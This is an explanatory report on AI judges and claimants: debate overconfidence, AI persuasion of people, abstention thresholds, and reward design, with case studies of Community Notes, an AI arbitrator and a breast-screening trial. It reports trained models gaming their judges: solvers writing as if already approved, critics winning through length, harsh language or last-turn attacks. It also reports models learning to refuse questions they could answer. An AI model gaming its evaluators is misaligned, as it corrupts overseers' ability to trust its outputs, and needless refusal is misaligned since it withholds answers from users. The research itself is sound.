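A judge may learn little from how sure each claimant is. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran 60 debates on policy motions between ten models, which privately estimated their chance of winning after each of three speeches. Only one side can win, so the estimates should average about 50%, but they averaged 73% after the opening speeches and 83% after the closing ones. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides finished at 75% or higher.

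Models that debated copies of themselves grew more confident of winning, from 64% to 75%. When they were told that their chance was exactly 50%, their average confidence started at 50% and still rose to 57%.

If both sides state 83% confidence, those figures don't help the judge decide which is right. The motions had no correct answer, and newer models may be better calibrated, so the exact figures may not carry over to factual disputes. The incentive to state high confidence probably will, because training claimants against a judge that gives weight to stated confidence rewards them for stating more of it. Developers can delete such statements before the judge reads the argument. They can also penalise claimants for confident errors, but only in cases where the correct answer eventually becomes known.

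### Persuading the human reviewer

Deferring to a person doesn't remove the problem if the claimant can persuade the person too. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) had people rate their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discuss it by text with a persuader, and rate it again. Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with a neutral chat. AI systems raised it by another 4.6 points. Among people who had opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person, depending on the group of human persuaders.

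Much of the AI systems' advantage seems to come from volume. The human debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about a minute and a half, while the AI systems wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held AI to human length and speed, it was as persuasive as debaters who had eight hours of coaching. A developer could impose similar limits on what a claimant sends to a reviewer, although in this experiment they only reduced AI's persuasiveness to that of a coached champion.

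These experiments measured changes of opinion rather than factual errors, and nobody argued the other side. A reviewer who discusses a doubtful case with the claimant alone would be much like a judge in a consultancy. Giving the reviewer the evidence and an opposing argument therefore seems safer than giving them a conversation with the claimant.

### When a stricter threshold does not help

Suppose a judge with a confidence threshold of 0.9 rules on 600 ordinary cases and gets 18 of them wrong, an error rate of 3%. It also rules on 70 cases in which the claimant is trying to deceive it, and gets 42 of those wrong. Its selective risk is then 60 errors in 670 verdicts, or 9%. A developer whose calibration set contained only ordinary cases would expect 3%, because exchangeability no longer holds. If the developer notices the extra errors and raises the threshold to 0.97, the results might look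 like this:

| Threshold | Ordinary verdicts (errors) | Verdicts on deceptive cases (errors) | All verdicts (errors) | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 600 (18) | 70 (42) | 670 (60) | 9.0% |
| 0.97 | 300 (3) | 50 (30) | 350 (33) | 9.4% |

The stricter threshold cuts the judge's error rate on ordinary cases from 3% to 1%. But under it, the judge withholds half of its ordinary verdicts and only 20 of its 70 verdicts on deceptive cases, where it is wrong 60% of the time at either threshold. Coverage nearly halves, and selective risk rises because deceptive cases make up a larger share of the remaining verdicts.

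Raising a threshold helps only if the verdicts it withholds are less reliable than the rest. Here, 27 of the 320 withheld verdicts are wrong, an error rate of 8.4%, slightly below the overall 9.0%. If the judge had been less sure of the deceptive cases, so that only 35 of them passed the stricter threshold and 21 of those were wrong, selective risk would have fallen to 7.2%. Something similar happened in the JEV study, where errors on elaborate wrong answers became rarer at higher confidence. If the claimants could instead reword their arguments until all 70 deceptive cases passed at 0.97, with the same 42 errors, selective risk would rise to 12%.

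The stricter threshold still reduces errors from 60 to 33, which may justify it if errors are very harmful and the default outcome goes against the claimant. However, the judge gives up 293 correct verdicts to avoid those 27 errors. By Chow's rule, the stricter threshold is worthwhile only if an abstention does less than about a twelfth as much harm as an error.

*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) reports the same pattern in classifiers that nobody was trying to deceive. Abstaining more often can lower accuracy on the groups where a classifier is already least accurate, because it can be more confident there when it is wrong than when it is right. The problem was worst when the classifier had learned a misleading shortcut. Abstaining improved accuracy for every group once the classifier had been trained to be about equally accurate on all of them. This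 suggests training a judge on known deceptive cases before relying on its abstention threshold, though claimants can invent new methods. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) cites evidence that models that screen chatbot replies for harm become less well calibrated under attack.

Independent evidence can help because it doesn't depend on the judge's confidence, which the claimant has manipulated. Suppose a search outside the claimant's control lets the judge correct half of its 42 errors on deceptive cases at the 0.9 threshold and changes nothing else. Selective risk would fall to 39 errors in 670 verdicts, or 5.8%, with no loss of coverage.

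The drawback is that the judge has to search in every case, because it can't tell from its confidence which cases are deceptive. That takes about 32 searches for each error corrected, and a judge that searched only when it expected to benefit would skip most of these searches. Checking a random sample would take fewer searches and correct few errors, but it could reveal that the error rate is closer to 9% than 3%.

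### Training a model against its judge

Training gives a claimant many chances to learn what a judge will accept. In reinforcement learning, a model produces several answers to a question, a judge scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. If a trick raises the score, the model will use it more often whether or not its answers are right, a problem researchers call reward hacking.

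*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a critic could prevent reward hacking in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). They trained a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash family on competition mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In the baseline, the model wrote a solution, the judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct, and the reward was the share of votes in favour.

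In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which saw the solution and wrote a short objection before the judge voted. The critic's reward was 1 minus the solver's. A longer version let the solver reply to the critic. The researchers used the answer key only to measure accuracy, except in a comparison run that used it as the reward.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
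|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after reading a critique | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The critic closed 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key. With the judge alone, rewards kept rising after accuracy peaked, but accuracy fell and the judge's verdicts became less closely related to the truth. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. Without an answer key, a developer wouldn't know when to stop the baseline training, so a method that keeps accuracy near its peak is more useful than the two-point difference suggests.

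The baseline solver learned to write as if the judge or a critic had already approved its answer. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions did this. Meanwhile, the judge's replies shrank from 3,000 words to 500, and it examined the mathematics less closely. Reward hacking developed even faster when the judge compared two solutions side by side, as many AI judges do.

A trick of this kind works on almost any problem, while a mathematical skill helps with only some. When Kenton and colleagues trained a model on a fifth of the problems, its skill at persuading the judge carried over to new problems better than its mathematical skill did. Yue and Vance saw a similar difference on factual questions. When a judge accepted a particular wrong answer, the student usually repeated the error only on that question, but when the grader rewarded long answers, the student gave longer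 answers to new questions in all eight runs. A few exploitable cases in training could therefore affect the judge's verdicts on many others.

Kenton and colleagues also instructed some solvers to give convincing wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and accuracy reached about the same peak as before, probably because solving the problem was still the easier way to win. They then weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its replies to 50 words. A critic instructed to mislead this judge kept inventing errors throughout training, and the judge kept accepting them. The solver's accuracy still improved, but the judge's verdicts became less reliable. In runs with ordinary instructions, letting the solver reply to the critic made up for much of the judge's weakness.

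Under a burden-of-proof rule, all the judges had to count a solution as incorrect if it relied on a result beyond standard undergraduate mathematics without proving it. The reason given in the prompt was that the solver might cite results that do not exist. A judge that cannot check a citation therefore rejects the solution instead of leaving the case open.

The researchers did not test the effect of this rule separately. The baseline also used it, so it cannot explain why debate did better. It evidently wasn't enough to stop the baseline solver from misleading the judge. It can also cause the judge to reject a right answer whose proof is incomplete. In training, this gives the solver a reason to write out its proofs, but it could discourage correct methods that take too long to prove in full.

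### Critics that learn to mislead the judge

A critic can also exploit the judge. In Kenton and colleagues' first debates, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. A limit of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle mistake. The researchers think debate training will lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players in some way.

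Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, report that without an effective restriction, a critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. The solver and critic were copies of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the judge was the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. In a four-turn version, the critic first agreed with the solution, then attacked it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer answer. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions, and its agreement with the answer key fell sharply after the first 50 training steps.

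Yet the solver's accuracy kept rising, and with the weak judge it rose further than in training without a critic. A likely reason is that the training compares eight attempts at the same question and rewards those that score above the group's average. If the judge accepts 5% of correct solutions and 1% of wrong ones, correct solutions still receive more reward on average. Such a judge can help train a solver even if it is useless for deciding whether a claim is true. The results come from one run of each version, and Wells and colleagues describe them only as signs of life.

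They suggest penalising the critic when the solver can show that an objection is spurious, or having both sides submit their final statements at the same time. Neither had been tested when they published the results.

It is less clear whether the critic has to keep learning. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained both sides and found that the judge became more accurate, but each debater had to defend an assigned answer. In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) imitated training by generating many responses and keeping those that did best with the judge. More rounds of debate made the judge harder to exploit, but improving the critic along with the solver had no measurable benefit. Kenton and colleagues, however, found that debates with a fixed critic did no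 better than having no critic.

The difference may come from how much the solver could change. Wells and colleagues point out that choosing the best of many responses can find only behaviour that a model already shows occasionally, while training can gradually build up behaviour that it almost never showed at the start. A fixed critic may work against selection but fail against training.

### Asking a stronger judge during training

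Developers can also reserve a stronger judge for uncertain comparisons. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) started with a reward model, a small model that quickly predicts which of two answers people would prefer. It also produced an uncertainty score, which rose when a pair of answers was unlike its training data. They sent pairs that scored above a threshold to DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model that reasons before judging.

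They tried this on RM-Bench, the benchmark of plain and elaborate answers from the JEV study:

| Who judges | Accuracy on all pairs | Accuracy when style favours the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 68.0% | 44.9% |
| A random 44% of pairs go to DeepSeek-R1 | 77.1% | 59.1% |
| The most uncertain 44% go to DeepSeek-R1 | 81.9% | 65.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 alone | 88.1% | 78.9% |

Sending uncertain pairs to the stronger judge worked better than sending random ones, including when style favoured the wrong answer. But many misleading pairs evidently looked familiar enough that the reward model judged them alone. In actual training, the benefit was small. The trained model won 29.8% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a test of chatbot answers, when uncertain pairs went to the stronger judge, 28.5% when a similar number of random pairs did, and 28.1% when none did. Differences this small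 could change if the training were repeated.

Unlike ordinary confidence, a score based on unfamiliarity might detect a new trick even when the reward model's confidence in its preference is high. But a claimant could learn to mislead the reward model with answers that look familiar. Xu and colleagues did not train a claimant to do this.

The stronger judge may not have a reliable preference either. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked judges to compare answers from the same model, as happens in training. Even the best judges, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave inconsistent preferences in nearly a quarter of these cases. Xu and colleagues allowed DeepSeek-R1 to declare a tie, and the training treated a tie as no difference between the two answers.

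### Rewards for undecided cases

When a training judge is allowed to abstain, the developer must decide how to score the abstentions. Treating a tie as no difference is one option. Suppose an accepted claim earns 1 point and a rejected claim loses 1. If the judge gives no verdict, the developer can drop the case from training, score it zero, or count it as a loss, and each choice teaches the claimant something different.

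Here is an invented example. A claimant with a false claim can argue it clearly, in which case the judge accepts it 20% of the time and rejects it 80% of the time. It can also argue confusingly, in which case the judge accepts 10%, rejects 10% and abstains on the rest. With a true claim, it can include the proper qualifications, so that the judge accepts 70%, rejects 5% and leaves 25% undecided. Or it can overstate the claim, so that the judge accepts 80% and rejects 20%. The average rewards are:

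| How the claimant argues | Drop undecided cases | Score them zero | Count them as losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claim, clear | −0.60 | −0.60 | −0.60 |
| False claim, confusing | 0 | 0 | −0.80 |
| True claim, with qualifications | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| True claim, overstated | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

With these numbers, dropping undecided cases or scoring them zero teaches the claimant to argue false claims confusingly, because an abstention is better for it than a probable rejection. Counting undecided cases as losses removes that advantage but rewards the claimant for leaving out qualifications. The result for true claims depends on the numbers chosen, but whatever the numbers, the more heavily the scoring penalizes an abstention, the more the claimant gains by making the judge sound certain.

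If the judge abstains mostly on hard questions, dropping those cases also means the model trains mostly on easy ones. Scoring undecided cases zero keeps the hard questions in, but the meaning of zero depends on the scale. In Kenton and colleagues' training, a rejected solution also scored zero, so a zero for an undecided case would count as a loss.

None of these experiments compared the three rules directly. Kenton and colleagues tried debates that allowed draws and found them no better than the baseline, but they give no details of how they scored a draw. Experiments on models that can decline to answer provide better evidence. In these, the claimant itself abstains instead of provoking the judge to abstain, but it faces a similar trade-off between a safe reward and a risky one.

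If a right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer loses λ points, then by Chow's rule a model with a probability p of being right should answer when

p > λ/(1 + λ).

*TIAR* (2026) points out that with a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, the model should answer when it is more likely right than wrong. With a penalty of 4, it should answer only when it is more than 80% likely to be right. *TIAR* proposes adjusting the reward for abstaining to the difficulty of the question. If a share p of the model's attempts at a question are right, the reward for abstaining is 1 − 2p, which ranges from 1 on questions the model always gets wrong to −1 on questions it always gets right.

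In practice, training can lead a model to answer or decline nearly every problem instead of settling at the threshold. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) reports training a small model on school mathematics problems, with rewards based on the answer key. When the penalty for wrong answers was a quarter of a critical value calculated in the paper, the model declined 1% to 3% of new problems, about as many as before training. At four times the critical value, it declined at least 99%, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training. It declined mainly the problems it found difficult only when the penalty was just above the critical value. The rewards were accurate, so a perfect judge would not have prevented these results.

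A judge that treats its own doubts as losses causes another problem, because its doubts may fall on one kind of question, as they did on former capitals in Yue and Vance's experiments. To measure the effect of those rejections, the researchers copied a strict judge's verdicts on 750 training questions and changed only those on twelve correct answers about former states. When all twelve were accepted, Llama-3.1-8B later refused to name 31% of the other former capitals it had known. It refused 85% when four were rejected and 97% when all twelve were.

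When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know" in models trained by strict judges, Llama gave the right capital for 95% of the questions it had refused, so training had not erased the answers. A majority vote of five judges did not help, because all five had the same doubt. Rewarding the model for agreeing with the majority of its own earlier answers did help, and the model still named about nine in ten of the capitals it could name before. That method needs no judge, but it would also reward any wrong answer the model gave consistently.

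The judge's own training can also discourage abstention. *VeriCUA* (2026) describes a judge that can run its own checks on whether a computer-using agent completed a task. During training, the judge received the lowest reward for leaving a case unresolved, to keep it from using up its allotted checks without reaching a verdict. This penalty makes sense when a few more checks can settle the case. But when they can't, even a random guess has a higher expected reward than abstaining, so the judge has no incentive to report that it doesn't know.

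The best rule probably depends on why the judge is undecided. If a solution relies on a result that the claimant could have proved, counting the case as a loss encourages the claimant to supply the proof. If the evidence conflicts, a loss penalises an honest claimant, and dropping the case or accepting "conflicting evidence" as a correct answer would do less harm. Using different rules requires a judge that can tell these cases apart, and the claimant would have a reason to make missing proof look like conflicting evidence.

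## Deployed systems: what happens to the cases left undecided

In a deployed system, an undecided case affects people, such as readers who see a misleading post without a correction. The three systems in this section handle doubtful cases differently. Community Notes, the fact-checking programme on the social network X, leaves most of them undecided. The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator sends every draft decision to a person. In MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial, AI decided which X-rays a second radiologist should read.

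| | Community Notes | AI arbitrator | MASAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a non-verdict or referral | Too few ratings, or support from one side only | Nothing, since a person reviews every case | A high risk score |
| Who receives the case | Other volunteers for two weeks, then nobody | A human arbitrator | A second radiologist |
| Default outcome | The post stays up without a note | No award until the arbitrator signs | One radiologist's reading stands |
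| Share left undecided | Most notes | None | None |
| Who gains | The author of the disputed post | Parties who want a quick decision | Radiologists, who have fewer X-rays to read |

### How Community Notes reaches a verdict

Volunteers on X write short notes on posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. From these ratings alone, an algorithm decides whether to display the note under the post. The note's writer is the claimant here and the algorithm is the judge, although it is not a language model and does not check facts.

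The algorithm looks for agreement between people who usually disagree. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, describe its core as a model that predicts each rating, counting "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0:

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ.

Here μ is the average tendency to rate notes as helpful, and iᵤ is how generous this rater is. The rater's viewpoint, fᵤ, is a position on a scale that the algorithm learns from past ratings and that usually matches political leaning, and fₙ is the note's slant. The note's helpfulness score, iₙ, is what remains after accounting for the other terms. X displays the note if iₙ is above 0.40 and rejects it if iₙ is below about −0.05. Otherwise, the status stays at "Needs More Ratings".

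Suppose μ and iᵤ add up to 0.4 for every rater, and 1,000 people rate a note. The 900 with a viewpoint of −0.5 all find it helpful, and the 100 with a viewpoint of 0.5 do not. The model fits a line from 1 on one side to 0 on the other, so its prediction for a rater in the middle is 0.5. The note's score is 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, and it stays undecided even though 90% of raters liked it. If 90% of the raters on each side had found it helpful, the line would be flat at 0.9 and the score would be 0.5, enough for display. (The real calculation also pulls scores towards zero, especially when a note has few ratings, and X applies further checks.)

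Unlike the confidence thresholds in earlier sections, the 0.40 threshold therefore sets a required level of agreement across viewpoints, not a required probability that the note is true.

### Why most notes stay undecided

Selvam and colleagues counted 1.85 million notes in data from January 2025. X had displayed 7.9% of them, rejected 4.0% and left 88.1% undecided, so coverage (the share decided) was about 12%. The share displayed has changed little since. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) found that 267,538 of the 3.1 million notes in the October 2026 data, or 8.5%, had "helpful" status.

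Some notes are undecided because few people have rated them, and others because they have many ratings but support from only one side. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, by X's own team (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), reports that 54% of undecided notes in June 2026 had fewer than ten ratings, effectively the minimum for display. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* covers notes written by AI between September 2025 and March 2026. Of roughly 22,500 undecided notes, 7,040 lacked ratings, and the algorithm had blocked the rest, about two thirds, for one-sided support.

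R Street Institute projects that X would display about 6,200 more notes if those 7,040 had enough ratings. That is probably far too high, because the projection uses the success rate among notes that received a verdict and leaves out those blocked for one-sided support. X displayed about 26% of the AI notes with enough ratings when the blocked notes are included. At that rate, it would display about 1,800 more.

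While a note is undecided, X demands more evidence by notifying contributors and listing notes that need ratings. According to *COMMUNITYNOTES* (2025), the algorithm stabilises the note's status after two weeks, so the demand for evidence usually ends in abstention. No professional fact-checker takes over. Meta ended its partnerships with fact-checkers in the United States when it adopted a similar system.

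Users of less common languages get even fewer verdicts. *Community Notes* (2025), a comparison across languages, found that 42 of the 48 languages with fewer than 100 notes had no note rated helpful.

### What readers see in the meantime

Until X displays a note, the post stays up unchanged, so the default outcome favours its author. Arora, Aouidef and Goel (2026), in *Community Notes Across Platforms*, cite a median delay of 18.1 hours between a post and its note. On average, half of a post's reposts happen within 6.25 hours. If the remaining reposts kept halving every 6.25 hours, about 87% of reposts would come before the note. Delays can be longer in a crisis. ISD's *The trust consensus paradox* found that 10% of a sample of popular false claims about two hurricanes in 2024 received a visible note, after 46 hours on average.

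Faster rating would remove only part of the delay. For health posts, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) reports a median of 10.4 hours before anyone wrote a note and another 7.2 hours before a verdict. Reusing old verdicts could help when claims recur. Arora and colleagues found that 140 of 340 claims corrected on X also appeared on Bluesky. For 48% of the matching posts, a note rated helpful already existed when the post appeared. But their program for matching notes to posts had a precision of 73%, so more than a quarter of its matches were wrong.

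People who write accurate posts can also lose out when no note appears. Wack and Warren collected 29,294 posts from early 2026 that users had asked Grok, X's AI assistant, to check. Of the posts on which Grok gave a true or false verdict, it judged about half to be true. Contributors wrote 2,981 notes confirming posts in the sample, but X's rules do not allow it to display such notes. A post without a note may therefore be accurate, unexamined or the subject of an unresolved dispute, and readers cannot tell which.

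Grok is an AI judge that seldom abstains. It typically replied within a minute, rated 20% of the posts it answered as mixed, and declined to judge 2%. X had displayed a note on 3.3% of all the posts in the sample. Grok's much higher coverage is little evidence of its accuracy. In the available test, on 188 posts from an earlier study that Wack and Warren cite, Grok agreed with a professional fact-checker 58% of the time. That figure is hard to interpret because the fact-checkers agreed with each other only 59% of the time.

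### Keeping a true note off the page

Requiring support from both sides should make it hard for a single group of raters to get a misleading note displayed, but it also makes it easier to hide an accurate one. In the earlier example, 90% of raters on each side found a note helpful, and its score was 0.5. If support on one side drops to 60%, the score falls to 0.35 and X removes the note, even if the post's author has persuaded no one that it is false.

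Some accounts have asked their followers to vote down notes on their posts. Columbia Journalism Review's *Get Noted* (2025) describes an account that had posted a false story about Jacqueline Kennedy. X displayed a corrective note about three hours after a contributor proposed it. The account then asked its more than 160,000 followers on Telegram, a messaging service, to rate the note as unhelpful, and about a day later the note's status had returned to "Needs More Ratings". The reporters found at least twenty similar appeals. They could not show that this one caused the reversal, and displayed notes often disappear. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found that 30% of the 43,782 notes displayed between November 2022 and July 2024 later lost that status.

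Coordinated raters might also get a poor note shown. In simulations on X's data, Selvam and colleagues found that fewer than ten coordinated ratings could lift up to 10.7% of lower-scoring notes over the threshold. X has since added a safeguard that recalculates the score using only ratings it requested from contributors, and withholds the note if the new score differs too much from the original. Requested ratings give the judge evidence that is harder for a claimant to control, but the safeguard works by abstaining, so it doesn't help an accurate note that hostile raters have pushed below the threshold.

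### What field data cannot show

X publishes its notes and ratings, so researchers can measure volumes, delays and how people behave when they have something to gain, but the data do not show which notes are correct. A note may be undecided because it is wrong, because few people saw it, or because one side dislikes a true statement.

Researchers can check a sample of notes themselves. One study that Miller and colleagues cite found that 97% of the notes it examined on COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites another study, which found that 74% of the misleading posts for which someone had written an accurate note never displayed it. Such checks depend on the researchers' own judgement and are easier on subjects with settled evidence.

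Truong and colleagues instead ran X's published algorithm on simulated notes whose true helpfulness they had set, so they could measure its errors exactly. When everyone rated every note and neither side was polarised, the algorithm withheld 1.3% of the helpful notes. With ratings as sparse as those on X, it withheld more than 40% in every condition they tried, even though all the raters were honest. Dishonest raters making up 5% to 20% of the total were enough to suppress the helpful notes they targeted. These error rates apply to X only as far as its raters resemble the simulated ones.

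### Notes written by AI

Since September 2025, X has let outside developers and its own team submit AI-written notes, while people still rate them. Miller and colleagues report that the number of notes displayed per day has risen by 86%. In June 2026, X's own program, the Community Writer, produced 52% of displayed notes and used 22% of all ratings.

It is less clear whether AI notes are better than human ones. In R Street's data, X displayed 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human notes, but the two groups covered different posts. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, compared 1,614 notes from their own AI writer with human notes on the same posts. X displayed 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human ones, even though left-wing, centrist and right-wing raters all marked the AI notes as helpful more often. The AI notes usually arrived later and received a median of 22 ratings,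 compared with 51 for the human notes. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher.

All these studies measure success by raters' approval, which the Community Writer also learns to obtain. X trained one of its models on what people had found helpful, added filters that predict approval, and let the system withdraw a note after as few as three ratings if it seems likely to fail. On the largest group of posts it monitored in June 2026, the system drafted notes for 76,787 posts, submitted notes for 8,981 and had notes displayed on 946. It therefore held back most of its drafts before any volunteer saw them. As in the experiments that trained claimants against a judge, approval could become a poorer guide to accuracy, and no one could detect this from the ratings alone.

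X also had to decide how undecided notes should count. The daily limit on an AI writer's submissions depends on its hit rate:

(displayed − rejected) ÷ (displayed + rejected + undecided).

A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows the maximum of 500. X calculates this rate over the past 14 days, leaving out undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings. In effect, it gives a score of zero to the other undecided notes, on which raters could not agree. This avoids penalizing writers when too few people rate their notes, but gives them a reason to avoid divisive posts. In R Street's data, X displayed 15.8% of AI notes on politics, compared with 18.0% of AI notes overall.

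AI writers also have trouble recognising when not to write a note. Raters said the post did not need a note in 51% of unhelpful ratings of AI notes, compared with 42% for human notes. In one case, an AI writer correctly identified the origin of a meme character but missed that the post was a joke.

### A human arbitrator for every case

The American Arbitration Association and its international division launched an AI arbitrator in November 2025. It handles two-party construction disputes that can be settled from documents alone, and both parties must agree to use it. According to their *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, the parties submit their claims and evidence, then check that the system has summarised them accurately. The AI drafts a decision that cites the record. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, revises it as needed and issues the final award.

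A system that learned to defer would send the arbitrator only the cases a person was more likely to get right. Here, drafts go to the arbitrator regardless of the AI's confidence, including those that are confidently wrong. The check on the summaries adds some protection, since each party has a reason to notice if the AI has left out that party's best evidence. However, the published procedure has no similar check by the parties on the draft's reasoning. The arbitrator reads a finished argument for one outcome, and a well-written case can sway people. If arbitrators tend to accept the draft, the party it favours has an advantage.

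No public figures show how often arbitrators change or discard a draft. A low rate could mean either that the drafts are good or that the reviews are superficial. The association could learn more by having other arbitrators decide a sample of the cases without seeing the drafts. It has projected that a typical small case will take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, according to *International Arbitration*, an article by the law firm Akin Gump.

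### A second reader for high-risk X-rays

The MASAI researchers randomly assigned women in Sweden's screening programme to standard reading by two radiologists or to AI-supported reading. The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. As *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* describes, examinations that scored 10 went to two radiologists and all others to one, so the AI never cleared a woman by itself.

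In the latest results, summarised in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, while their reading workload fell by 44%. That reduction implies that roughly 12% of examinations received a second reading. The AI also gave radiologists decision support, so the extra detections may not be due to the referral rule.

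Unlike Community Notes, the MASAI trial had a later check on cases that nobody had flagged, because some missed cancers are found before the next screening. These cancers were 12% less common with AI, although the difference was not statistically significant. But nobody in the trial was trying to deceive the system, and tumours do not change in response to how they are scored.
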